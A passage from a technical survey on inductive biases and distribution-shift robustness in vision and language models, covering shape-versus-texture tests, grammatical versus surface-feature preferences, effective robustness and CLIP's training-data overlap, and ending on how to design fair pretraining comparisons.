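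A network that always goes by shape scores 1, and one that always goes by colour scores −1. The other two rules from the first section's table, "red or square" and "red and square", give the same answer to every test image. The formula is undefined for them, so they score 0 by convention. A network that guesses also scores 0, so the results for squares and circles are worth checking separately before concluding that a network with a score near 0 has no preference.

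### Shape and texture in images

In the best-known test of this kind, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*) studied convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet photographs, in which an object's shape and texture both help to predict its label. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin.

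As a control, the researchers built these images only from object and texture pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People and networks then sorted the conflicting images into 16 categories. The researchers told participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

The score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

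Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the preference for texture. Networks that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels still had the right label among their top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images, so a network can do well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. They therefore repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. On this stylised version, the patch-based networks' top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on it chose the shape in 81% of conflicts, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet. The training and test images were made with different style-transfer methods, so the network could not just have adapted to one method's quirks.

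The retrained network also coped better with almost every image distortion tested, except blurring, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Its preference for shape did not improve transfer by itself. An object detector that started from this network scored 70.6, against 70.7 for one that started from the standard network. The detector's score rose to 74.0 when the network was trained on both stylised and ordinary images, and to 75.1 when it was then trained further on ordinary ones.

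### What the suppression test changes

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of the conflicting images. The transferred "texture" included colours and pieces of outline, and it covered the background, so it filled more of the image than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

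Their broader objection is that putting cues in conflict shows which one a model follows, but not whether the model needs it. For example, a network might be able to recognise a cat from either its fur or its outline, and follow the fur when the two disagree. This network prefers texture, but it would lose little accuracy without the fur texture because it could still use the outline.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 images, and the people chose from written category names instead of icons. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy each kept.

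| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50's performance dropped most when the shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

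The first half of that conclusion is less secure than it looks in the table, because the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture information, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy with half the texture intact might lose much more if all the texture were removed. Comparisons down a column are safer, since every network and person received the same treatment. They show that the basic ResNet-50 was more sensitive than people to the loss of texture and to the loss of local shape.

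The two studies also define shape and texture differently. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues' texture images often showed many copies of the object side by side, such as a wall of bottles. Burgert and colleagues would probably count much of such an image as local shape.

CNNs are not texture-biased by nature. ResNet-50 behaved differently when Geirhos and colleagues changed its training images, and again when Burgert and colleagues tested a version trained for longer with stronger augmentation. ImageNet-trained CNNs with basic training do depend on local detail more than people do, but it is still unsettled whether that detail is mostly surface pattern or mostly fragments of outline.

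Architecture may still matter, since EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape despite its more modern training. CLIP's results came closest to people's. Burgert and colleagues attribute this to learning from captions, but CLIP also learned from different images.

ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. The difference need not reflect a preference, because colour may carry more of the information in a skin or tissue image. An ambiguous training set avoids this problem by making both features equally informative.

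A preference for shape is also a poor predictor of robustness. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on stylised images can improve robustness independently of shape preference, and that neither a shape preference nor a texture preference reliably predicts how well a model generalises.

### Grammar and surface features in text

Language offers many pairs of features that can predict the same label. Warstadt and colleagues paired four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In one, every sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 have neither property. A simplified training set might contain these sentences:

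- "The dog that barked was chasing a cat" (label 1)
- "A dog that was barking chased a cat" (label 0)

The second sentence also contains an "-ing" verb, but not as its main verb, so a model can't find the grammatical rule by looking for the ending alone. The test includes sentences like "A dog that barked was chasing a cat", whose label is 1 under the grammatical rule and 0 under the rule based on the presence of "the". Warstadt and colleagues generated the test sentences from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by recognising a template.

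The experiments used RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained to fill in masked words. Twelve versions were pretrained for the experiments, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. Every model went through the same fine-tuning at three learning rates, for a total of 3,471 runs.

In the control tasks, most models learned nearly every feature almost perfectly, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned two grammatical features poorly. Warstadt and colleagues dropped the runs that scored below 0.7 on the relevant control.

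In the ambiguous tasks, all the models pretrained for the study mostly followed surface features. Only the public version favoured grammatical features with any regularity, and even it often followed surface ones. The preference also depended on which features were paired. Most models favoured grammar over sentence length, but strongly favoured whether a sentence was in title case over grammar.

To measure how strong the surface preference was, Warstadt and colleagues replaced a small share of the ambiguous training sentences with ones that supported only the grammatical rule, a method they call inoculation. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule at a share between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely.

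A model can detect a grammatical feature long before it prefers to use it, so a good linear probe score does not mean that the model will use the feature after fine-tuning.

The amount of text alone may not have caused the change. Warstadt and colleagues chose smaller networks for the smaller datasets to avoid overfitting, so network size varied along with the amount of data. The public model also learned from a broader mixture of sources, and later research suggests that some kinds of text favour hierarchical grammar more than others. The general point that pretraining can change a network's biases has held up. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, a 2025 review of neural networks and symbolic thought, concludes that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch.

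### Predicting the preference

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. They started from a failure of BERT, another pretrained language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, it labels "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because both sentences contain the same words. Yet classifiers using BERT's features can identify who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy.

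They hypothesize that two quantities determine which feature the model prefers. The first is how easily the model can extract each feature. The second is how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the spurious feature. They measure this evidence as the share of examples where the spurious feature appears without the target feature, which is the one that determines the label.

They measure extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and before each new block both sides train a classifier on the labels sent so far. A label to which the classifier gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label given 50% probability takes 1 bit and one given 99% takes about 0.01. A feature that the classifier learns quickly therefore needs fewer bits in total.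 As *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) explains, the measure reflects both the accuracy a classifier reaches and the effort needed to reach it. Dividing the spurious feature's description length by the target's gives the target's relative extractability.

Lovering and colleagues first tested a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, the two features were about equally easy to extract, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contained the spurious feature without the target. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network still relied on the spurious feature even with far more such examples.

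In the second case, transmitting the first-and-last feature for 200,000 sequences took about 398,000 bits, nearly twice the 200,000 needed to send the labels directly. The network had overfitted and could barely learn the feature in a general form, so its failure may reflect inability more than preference.

In the more relevant experiments, which used pretrained models, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of target and spurious features. They report statistically significant correlations that support the hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measure to models fine-tuned with rewards instead of labelled examples.

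This could explain why Warstadt and colleagues' smaller models passed the controls but still relied on surface features, since a model can reach near-perfect accuracy on two features by the end of training even if one took much longer to learn. It also fits Anguita and colleagues' analysis, in which features that mattered in pretraining carry a lower penalty in fine-tuning. But Lovering and colleagues measured extractability while letting all the network's weights change, so the measure already includes some of the fine-tuning behaviour it is meant to predict.

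### From two features to a world model

A pretrained model may also have learned a world model, meaning a description of the hidden state behind the data, such as the positions of pieces on a game board. The inductive bias probe from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* extends the procedure to this case. It uses many small training sets instead of one ambiguous one, and the labels in each set depend only on the supposed state.

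The simplest example is a marker that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. A model first learns to predict the next move in long sequences of moves. The researchers then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 sequences, each with the label of the marker's final position. They do this 100 times with new labels, starting from the same pretrained model each time.

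The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. If the model extrapolates from position, it should give them the same label in every round. The first score measures how often predictions agree for sequences that end in the same state, and the second measures how often they differ for sequences that end in different states. Both are scaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model that always predicted the label 1 would get a perfect first score but fail the second.

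Pretraining raised a transformer's first score from 0.27 to 0.48 but lowered its second from 0.74 to 0.68. An LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, pretraining left the transformer's first score at about 0.70 and lowered its second from 0.84 to 0.62, although the pretrained model nearly always predicted legal moves.

In further tests, the Othello models were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This makes sense given the pretraining task, since a model can predict legal moves without tracking every piece.

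In the planetary test from the first section, the transformer learned from 10 million simulated solar systems and predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). It was then fine-tuned to predict forces, but a search for a formula that matched those predictions found a different, physically meaningless law in each of five samples of solar systems. The same search found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

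The result may depend on the training set-up. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no built-in indication that neighbouring tokens represent neighbouring places. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to missing built-in biases, including spatial smoothness and a focus on recent time steps. Transformers with a long context learned a model based on the geometry of the whole orbit, as Kepler's was, while those with a short context learned one based on local forces, as Newton's was.

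There is also a problem with the claim, mentioned in the first section, that models with better probe scores transfer better. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* supports it with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between a combined probe score and accuracy on three new Othello tasks, but omits their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so higher probe scores went with lower accuracy across the ten pretrained and untrained models. For instance, pretraining the transformer raised its accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75.4% to 95.6%, even though its probe scores did not improve. The probe may still describe how a model extrapolates from few examples, but these results do not show that higher scores predict better transfer.

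### Whether fine-tuning creates the preference

Fine-tuning changes a model, so a preference that appears afterwards may not come from pretraining. When all the fine-tuning examples share a theme, a model can reduce its error by encoding that theme on every input, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) interprets as a form of overfitting. Fine-tuning on sentences generated from a few templates might have a similar effect. Fine-tuning could also hide a preference by overwriting it or by being too brief to bring it out.

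One reply is that the preference belongs to the pretrained weights and fine-tuning together. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model needs to know what the fine-tuned model will do. This is reasonable, but it means a result for one way of fine-tuning may not hold for another.

Comparisons that hold fine-tuning fixed give a stronger reply. Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on the same sentences with the same learning rates, so differences between the models must come from before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could still have pushed every model towards surface features, so the finding that the public RoBERTa favoured grammar more than the others did is more secure than any claim about its absolute preference.

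Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on the fine-tuning setup. For the Othello transformer, going from 50 to 500 fine-tuning steps moved both probe scores by no more than 0.01. Going from 10 to 500 examples had a far larger effect, moving the scores from 0.86 and 0.36 to 0.58 and 0.85. This change was larger than the one from pretraining, and the ranking of architectures also changed, so a single setting is not enough to determine which architecture has the stronger bias.

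Some tests avoid extra training. Geirhos and colleagues applied their test directly to networks trained on ImageNet, although nobody had made shape and texture equally informative in that dataset. With language models, researchers can put the examples in the prompt. In one test, three leading models from mid-2025 received a planet's positions and ten force values, but were not told that the values were forces. They mostly predicted the remaining values poorly. No weights changed, so fine-tuning cannot have caused the errors. But the models may have known Newton's law and failed to recognise that it applied.

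## Measuring robustness under natural distribution shift

In the tests described so far, researchers decide what changes between training and testing, such as an object's size or surface texture. Outside the laboratory, many things change at once, and nobody has a full list of them. For example, a wildlife camera in a new forest has a different angle, background and light from the cameras that took the training photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if it alters existing images, for instance by adding noise or blur.

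Several natural test sets share their categories with ImageNet:

- ImageNetV2 contains new photographs from a repeat of the original collection procedure.
- ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual camera angles.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

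Models that do well on ordinary ImageNet images usually do well on shifted images too, so comparing two models' robustness by their accuracy on those shifted images mostly picks out the better classifier. Comparing how far each model's accuracy falls doesn't solve the problem, since the usual fall depends on the model's accuracy on the ordinary images.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a model does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts. They call the difference effective robustness, and measuring it takes five steps:

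1. Collect many models that learned from the same training data without any special treatment for robustness.
2. Test each model on the unshifted and the shifted images.
3. Transform both accuracies with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where plain accuracies would bend away from a straight line.
4. Plot the transformed accuracies against each other and fit a straight line.
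5. For a new model, use the line to predict its shifted accuracy from its unshifted accuracy, then subtract the prediction from the actual result.

In symbols,

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on unshifted and shifted images, w and b are the slope and intercept of the line, expit is the inverse of the logit, and ρ is the effective robustness.

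For an example with invented numbers, suppose that baseline models with 50% accuracy on unshifted images score 30% on shifted ones, and that those with 80% score 60%. The line through these two points has w ≈ 0.904 and b ≈ −0.847. Two new models then arrive:

| Invented model | Unshifted | Shifted | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 58% | 48.0% | 10.0 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 75.7% | 0.3 points |

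For model A, logit(0.70) is about 0.847, so the line gives 0.904 × 0.847 − 0.847, or about −0.08, which is 48.0% after applying expit. Model B has the higher shifted accuracy, but no higher than one would expect from such a good classifier. It falls 14 points, which is less than the 20 points that the two baseline groups lose but about what a baseline model at 90% would lose.

Model B is still the better choice for labeling the shifted images. A treatment can even raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness. This is the treated model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus that of the same model without the treatment. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. The relative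 robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points.

### What moves a model off the line

The line fits a surprisingly wide range of models and datasets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and transformed their accuracies with the probit, which is much like the logit. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. For 162 models that classified satellite images, it explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on images from later years.

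More training data of the same kind raises a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. Taori and colleagues cut the number of images per ImageNet class by factors of up to 32, and Miller and colleagues trained on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell in both experiments, but effective robustness stayed the same. Similarly, in the composition tests, more images of familiar combinations did little to help models with unfamiliar ones.

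Methods that protect models against synthetic shifts rarely helped with natural ones. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models. Among those with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness to ImageNetV2. Effective robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with it (−0.05).

Larger and more varied datasets helped more, though unevenly. Two models trained on Google's collection of 300 million images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points on ImageNetV2, but they differed in architecture and training method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the data. Gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, where the best model with extra data reached 29.1 points.

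Miller and colleagues also studied models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, these models were more accurate but stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a network pretrained on ImageNet learns to handle many viewpoints, which helps with a new camera position but not with satellites that always look straight down.

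ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning lost less accuracy on the new test set than the CIFAR-10 line predicted. This fits other evidence that fine-tuning can reduce robustness.

### Why there is a line, and where it fails

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes have their centres at μ and −μ, with equal random noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift moves the centre μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the noise by γ. (This β is just a number, unlike the baseline function above.) The new accuracy is

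acc₂ = Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ))

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. The term θ·Δ therefore nearly vanishes, which leaves

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

This is a straight line after the probit transformation, and its slope is the same for every classifier.

The argument fails if θ depends on Δ. Pretraining data may contain information about the shift, so that the classifier's weights point partly along Δ and the model rises above the line. The formula doesn't distinguish a model that learned something general from one pretrained on the shifted kind of image.

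Other departures from the linear trend have nothing to do with pretraining. On ImageNet-A, the plot bends sharply at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to select the images. Weaker models score close to chance, while above the bend each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit two lines instead of one.

In a test on tissue samples, accuracy at familiar hospitals had no clear linear relationship with accuracy at a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit (R² = 0.44). The simple model predicts this because such noise does not follow the pattern of variation in the images. Matching the noise to that pattern raised R² to 0.93.

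The slope can even be negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift.

A model's height above the line fitted to the baseline models' accuracies means little if those accuracies are widely scattered around the line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to check for this scatter when the shifted images have no labels. It compares how often pairs of models agree with each other on the original and shifted images. If the agreement rates lie on a line, the accuracies usually do too.

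### Which data count as unshifted

ImageNet is a sensible reference for models trained on it. But CLIP was trained on captioned web images, so ImageNet is itself something of a distribution shift for CLIP. Early reports of CLIP's exceptional effective robustness used ImageNet as the only reference.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that measured robustness depends on the choice of reference test set. They compared the accuracy on ImageNetV2, the shifted test set, of ImageNet models and CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. When ImageNet was the reference, the YFCC models were mostly more accurate on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet models with the same reference accuracy. The order reversed when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. Each group looked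 robust when the reference came from a distribution it had not trained on, because its low accuracy there lowered the accuracy predicted for it on ImageNetV2.

Shi and colleagues replaced the line with a plane that uses both references:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b)

Here x is accuracy on ImageNet and y is accuracy on a test set from the other training source. The plane was fitted to models trained on each source alone and on mixtures of the two. The table gives average effective robustness in percentage points for a second comparison, between ImageNet models and CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned images from LAION, a public web collection.

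| Shifted test | ImageNet models, one reference | ImageNet models, two references | LAION models, one reference | LAION models, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −1.21 | 0.05 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.45 | −0.54 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.63 | −0.72 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | −1.90 | 1.14 | 4.24 | 1.77 |

With two references, the average advantage of the LAION models fell from 5.96 points to zero. The plane also fit much better, with R² on ImageNet-R rising from 0.22 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues tested publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION that they had not used to fit the plane. The average advantage of these models fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

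Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models used without fine-tuning have no better effective robustness than ordinary classifiers. Their method tests whether CLIP generalises better than its accuracy on both ImageNet and LAION images would predict. But a CLIP model's accuracy on LAION images is partly a result of pretraining on LAION, so holding it fixed removes much of what pretraining contributed. The conclusion is therefore narrow, and CLIP's higher accuracy on sketches still matters to a developer who needs a model that recognises them.

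The method also requires knowledge of the training data, which rules out many commercial models. It assumes that the "shifted" images are unfamiliar to every model, which is doubtful for models trained on web data.

### When the pretraining data already contain the shift

LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues reported these figures in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They also found that CLIP's accuracy on a sketch rises with its similarity to the nearest training image, from 35% for sketches with no close match to as much as 69% for those with near-copies in the training data.

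This correlation doesn't prove that the similar images caused CLIP's success, since common and easily recognised subjects may also have more matches on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the similar images and retrained CLIP. They first removed duplicates from LAION, which halved its size, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image, so the remaining collection was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was.

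Removing near-copies of the ImageNet-Sketch test images from CLIP's training data eliminated 8.3 million of 201 million images and reduced accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set would be expected to score about 14%. The corresponding removal for ImageNet-R reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

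However, the deletion left many other sketches in place. CLIP might still have learned to recognize a sketched dog from sketched cats and photographed dogs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the most thorough deletion were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before it.

This time they removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on most of the LAION labels. With these classifiers they extracted 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets for CLIP models trained from scratch on about 57 million images each.

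| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample. On most of the rendition tests, the ratio of the two accuracies stayed around 0.4 for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap. Adding only clear renditions restored the accuracy, as the second and third rows show, so removing ambiguous images did not cause the drop.

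The two experiments are compatible. In terms of the earlier factor grids, the 2023 experiment was closer to a composition test, since CLIP's training data still included other images in the sketch style. The 2024 experiment withheld the style itself, as an interpolation or extrapolation split withholds a factor value. CLIP apparently handles new pictures in a familiar style much better than pictures in a style that was rare in its training data.

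Mayilvahanan and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that training on web-scale data creates only an illusion of generalisation to new domains. An accuracy of 17.8% is well above chance on tests with hundreds of categories, though a few stray renditions in the "natural" set may have contributed to it. Models that had seen more photographs also needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy, so models do learn something from photographs that carries over. On natural shifts such as ObjectNet, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so renditions in the training data cannot explain that part of CLIP's robustness.

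The result matters most for interpreting high scores. A developer who wants to classify sketches can include sketches in the pretraining data, but good accuracy on sketches is then little evidence of how the model would handle a style missing from those data.

### Tests built for models trained on the web

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the older benchmark ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar conditions, because its blur, noise and compression artefacts are common on the web. Their own benchmark uses six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. Each distortion comes in five strengths, and models sort the images into 16 broad classes.

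To check that the distortions in LAION-C are unusual, Li and colleagues compared the benchmark's image features with those of LAION. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, where larger means less similar. They also point to the models' lower accuracy on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, because the images may be hard for reasons other than being unfamiliar. Li and colleagues had adjusted the strongest distortions until either people or a standard vision transformer performed at chance.

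The distorted images still contain enough information to recognise the objects. Fine-tuning a large vision transformer on the same distortions raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers.

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines. The comparison used the best model for each distortion, so it does not show that any single model outperformed people on all of them. It suggests that some web-trained models can handle distortions they have probably never seen, which is evidence against the idea that their robustness comes entirely from familiar test images. But LAION-C is a synthetic benchmark, and Taori and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that models would rank the same way on natural shifts.

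*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues that most older tests were designed around the mistakes of ImageNet models and so may miss the spurious features that CLIP learns. The paper introduces CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs divided into two groups, one with common backgrounds and the other with plausible but unusual ones (such as a polar bear on grass instead of snow).

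CLIP models were clearly less accurate on the unusual backgrounds. This drop appeared across architectures and pretraining datasets, though it was limited for ImageNet models. Larger models and better pretraining data reduced it. Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that CLIP's training objective provides no extra protection against spurious features.

Later work has confirmed the gap but questioned its cause. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found gaps of more than 5 percentage points for every CLIP model it examined. It then separated objects from their backgrounds before classifying them. For two large models, the gaps stayed almost unchanged, at around 10 and 6 points, so the background alone can't explain them.

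*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masks parts of the images and attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture, and confusion between similar categories. It introduces another benchmark, COVAR, which varies these properties systematically for each category. *From What to How* (2025) even finds that CLIP is more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers are, but much worse with words that have two meanings, such as "crane", and with text inside images.

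CounterAnimal gives good evidence that CLIP has trouble with one group of photographs, but weaker evidence that backgrounds are the reason, because its two groups contain different photographs that can differ in other ways too. Placing the same animal on several backgrounds would isolate the effect of the background. The comparison with ImageNet models also needs care, because Wang and colleagues designed the dataset to expose CLIP's weaknesses, much as selecting images for ImageNet-A exposed ResNet-50's weaknesses.

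### How to judge a claim of robustness

When someone claims that pretraining on a certain dataset made a model robust, a reader can check the claim as follows:

1. Identify the shift, and find the model's accuracy on both the unshifted and the shifted images.
2. Look at the baseline models. They should be numerous, share their training data and lie close to a line. If they don't lie close to one, compare shifted accuracies directly, over several training runs.
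3. Calculate effective robustness, then check that the model's shifted accuracy also improved.
4. Repeat the calculation with a reference test drawn from the model's own pretraining data. If the ranking reverses, the first result depended on the choice of reference.
5. Search the pretraining data for near-copies of the test images, and then for other images of the same style or setting. If the data are private, high accuracy can't establish that the model generalises to unfamiliar conditions.
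6. If the claim names a cause, such as the background, look for a test that changes only that.
7. Check what else differs between the models besides their pretraining data.

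## Designing a fair comparison between pretraining choices

Released models usually differ in data, task, size and training time all at once, so a gap between two models' scores does not show which of these differences mattered. For example, the public RoBERTa and the models that Warstadt and colleagues pretrained differed in both the amount and the mixture of text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) give this problem as a reason for training more than 1,000 language models of their own.

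### Two datasets and two tasks

A two-by-two design separates the effect of the data from the effect of the task. Researchers pretrain the same network on each combination of two datasets and two tasks, adapt all four models in the same way, and give them the same test. The accuracies below, on a test set of sketches, are invented.

| | Predict labels | Fill in masked patches |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 40% | 44% |
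| Photographs and drawings | 50% | 62% |

Adding drawings raises accuracy by 10 points when the task is predicting labels and by 18 when it is filling in patches. The average, 14 points, is the main effect of the data. Switching from labels to patches adds 4 points with photographs only and 12 with the mixed dataset, so the main effect of the task is 8 points. The interaction is the difference between the two data effects, 18 − 10, which is also 8 points, so drawings help more when the network learns by filling in patches.

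Comparing only the 40% and 62% models would show a 22-point gap. The data could account for 10 or 18 of those points, depending on which task one holds fixed.

A main effect can also hide an interaction. If the table had 40% and 50% in the top row and 50% and 40% in the bottom row, both main effects would be zero, even though changing either choice with the other held fixed would change accuracy by 10 points. The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. A rise from 80% to 90% is larger in points than a rise from 90% to 95.3%, but the two are about equal on the logit scale that Taori and colleagues used.

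The pretraining datasets being compared should differ as little as possible except in the property of interest. Removing chosen classes from one dataset changes fewer other properties than switching to a different dataset. An experiment that begins by training on synthetic sequences needs a control trained on natural text for those steps instead.

### What to hold equal

A common estimate of training compute is 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens seen in training. Training the same network on the same number of tokens therefore takes the same amount of compute whichever dataset is used. When researchers compare tasks, one task may need more computation per example, so they have to choose between matching examples and matching compute, and should report which they matched.

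Whether two training runs use similar amounts of data can depend on whether we count images or pixels. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained networks to locate objects in COCO, a set of about 118,000 everyday photographs. One network started from ImageNet weights, which typically take about 100 passes through 1.28 million images, and then trained for 24 passes through COCO. Another started from random weights and trained for 72 passes through COCO. Including pretraining, the first network processed about 15 times as many images as the second but nearly the same number of pixels, because the COCO images were much larger.

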